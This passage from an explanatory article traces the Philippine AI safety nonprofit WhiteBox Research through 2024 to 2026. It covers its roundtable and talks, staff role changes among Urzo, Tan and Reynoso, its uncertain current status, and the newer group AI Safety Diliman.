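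WhiteBox was also doing more public work. In October 2024, it and the Philippine government's technology institute, DOST-ASTI, helped another nonprofit, AI Safety Asia, organise an online roundtable on whether AI safety should focus on existential risks or a wider range of dangers. DOST-ASTI announced the event in *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable on Asia’s Perspective* (2024), which shows that a government agency was willing to be publicly associated with WhiteBox barely a year after its founding.

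In the same month, most likely of the same year, Ayrton San Joaquin gave a talk in Manila and on Zoom about his path into safety research, and 36 people attended. Tan had named him in 2023 as one of the people in EA Philippines with a strong interest in AI safety. When WhiteBox Research published *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*, the page for the talk, he was helping to write safety standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Events like these are a cheap way to find future applicants, and they show that the team is building a wider community around its narrow course.

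### Urzo's changing role

Tahimic, who taught alongside Urzo, left for health reasons in spring 2024, and Reynoso took on much more of the work. Reynoso had graduated in computer science from the University of the Philippines Diliman in 2023 and had a day job as a machine learning engineer for an Australian startup. WhiteBox hired him as a part-time teaching assistant in February 2024 and soon gave him more responsibility and a half-time contract until August. By July he was Programs Associate, and he later became Learning Director and designed an interpretability curriculum.

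In July 2024 Urzo was Co-Founder and Strategy Director, and Tan was Co-Founder and Operations Director. Reynoso was advising hackathon teams and outside researchers were mentoring the fellows, so Urzo had probably moved some way from teaching towards deciding what the organisation should do. But the proposal from that summer still has Urzo and Reynoso spending "considerable time" learning interpretability so that they could guide the next fellows better.

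That title is the latest on public record for Urzo, but it is more than two years old, and Urzo may no longer hold it. It is also unclear whether WhiteBox is still active in late 2026. In 2025 it was running a cohort and collecting donations through Players Philanthropy Fund, a Texas charity that hosts it as a project. Tan is still listed as a co-founder on his Manifund profile, but people keep that description long after an organisation stops work. Reynoso has left and has since held a research fellowship in interpretability at Pivotal Research.

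AI Safety Diliman, a newer group in Manila at Reynoso's old university, prepares people early in their careers for alignment research or AI governance. It focuses more on the problems of a country that imports its AI systems and has no control over how foreign companies train them. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), its first governance cohort was due to present its projects in May 2026, including one on how AI tools are changing work in the country's outsourcing industry. The group's president is Villasis, who was on the team that won the 2024 hackathon, and Reynoso has spoken at one of its events. These ties are not evidence that the group grew out of WhiteBox.
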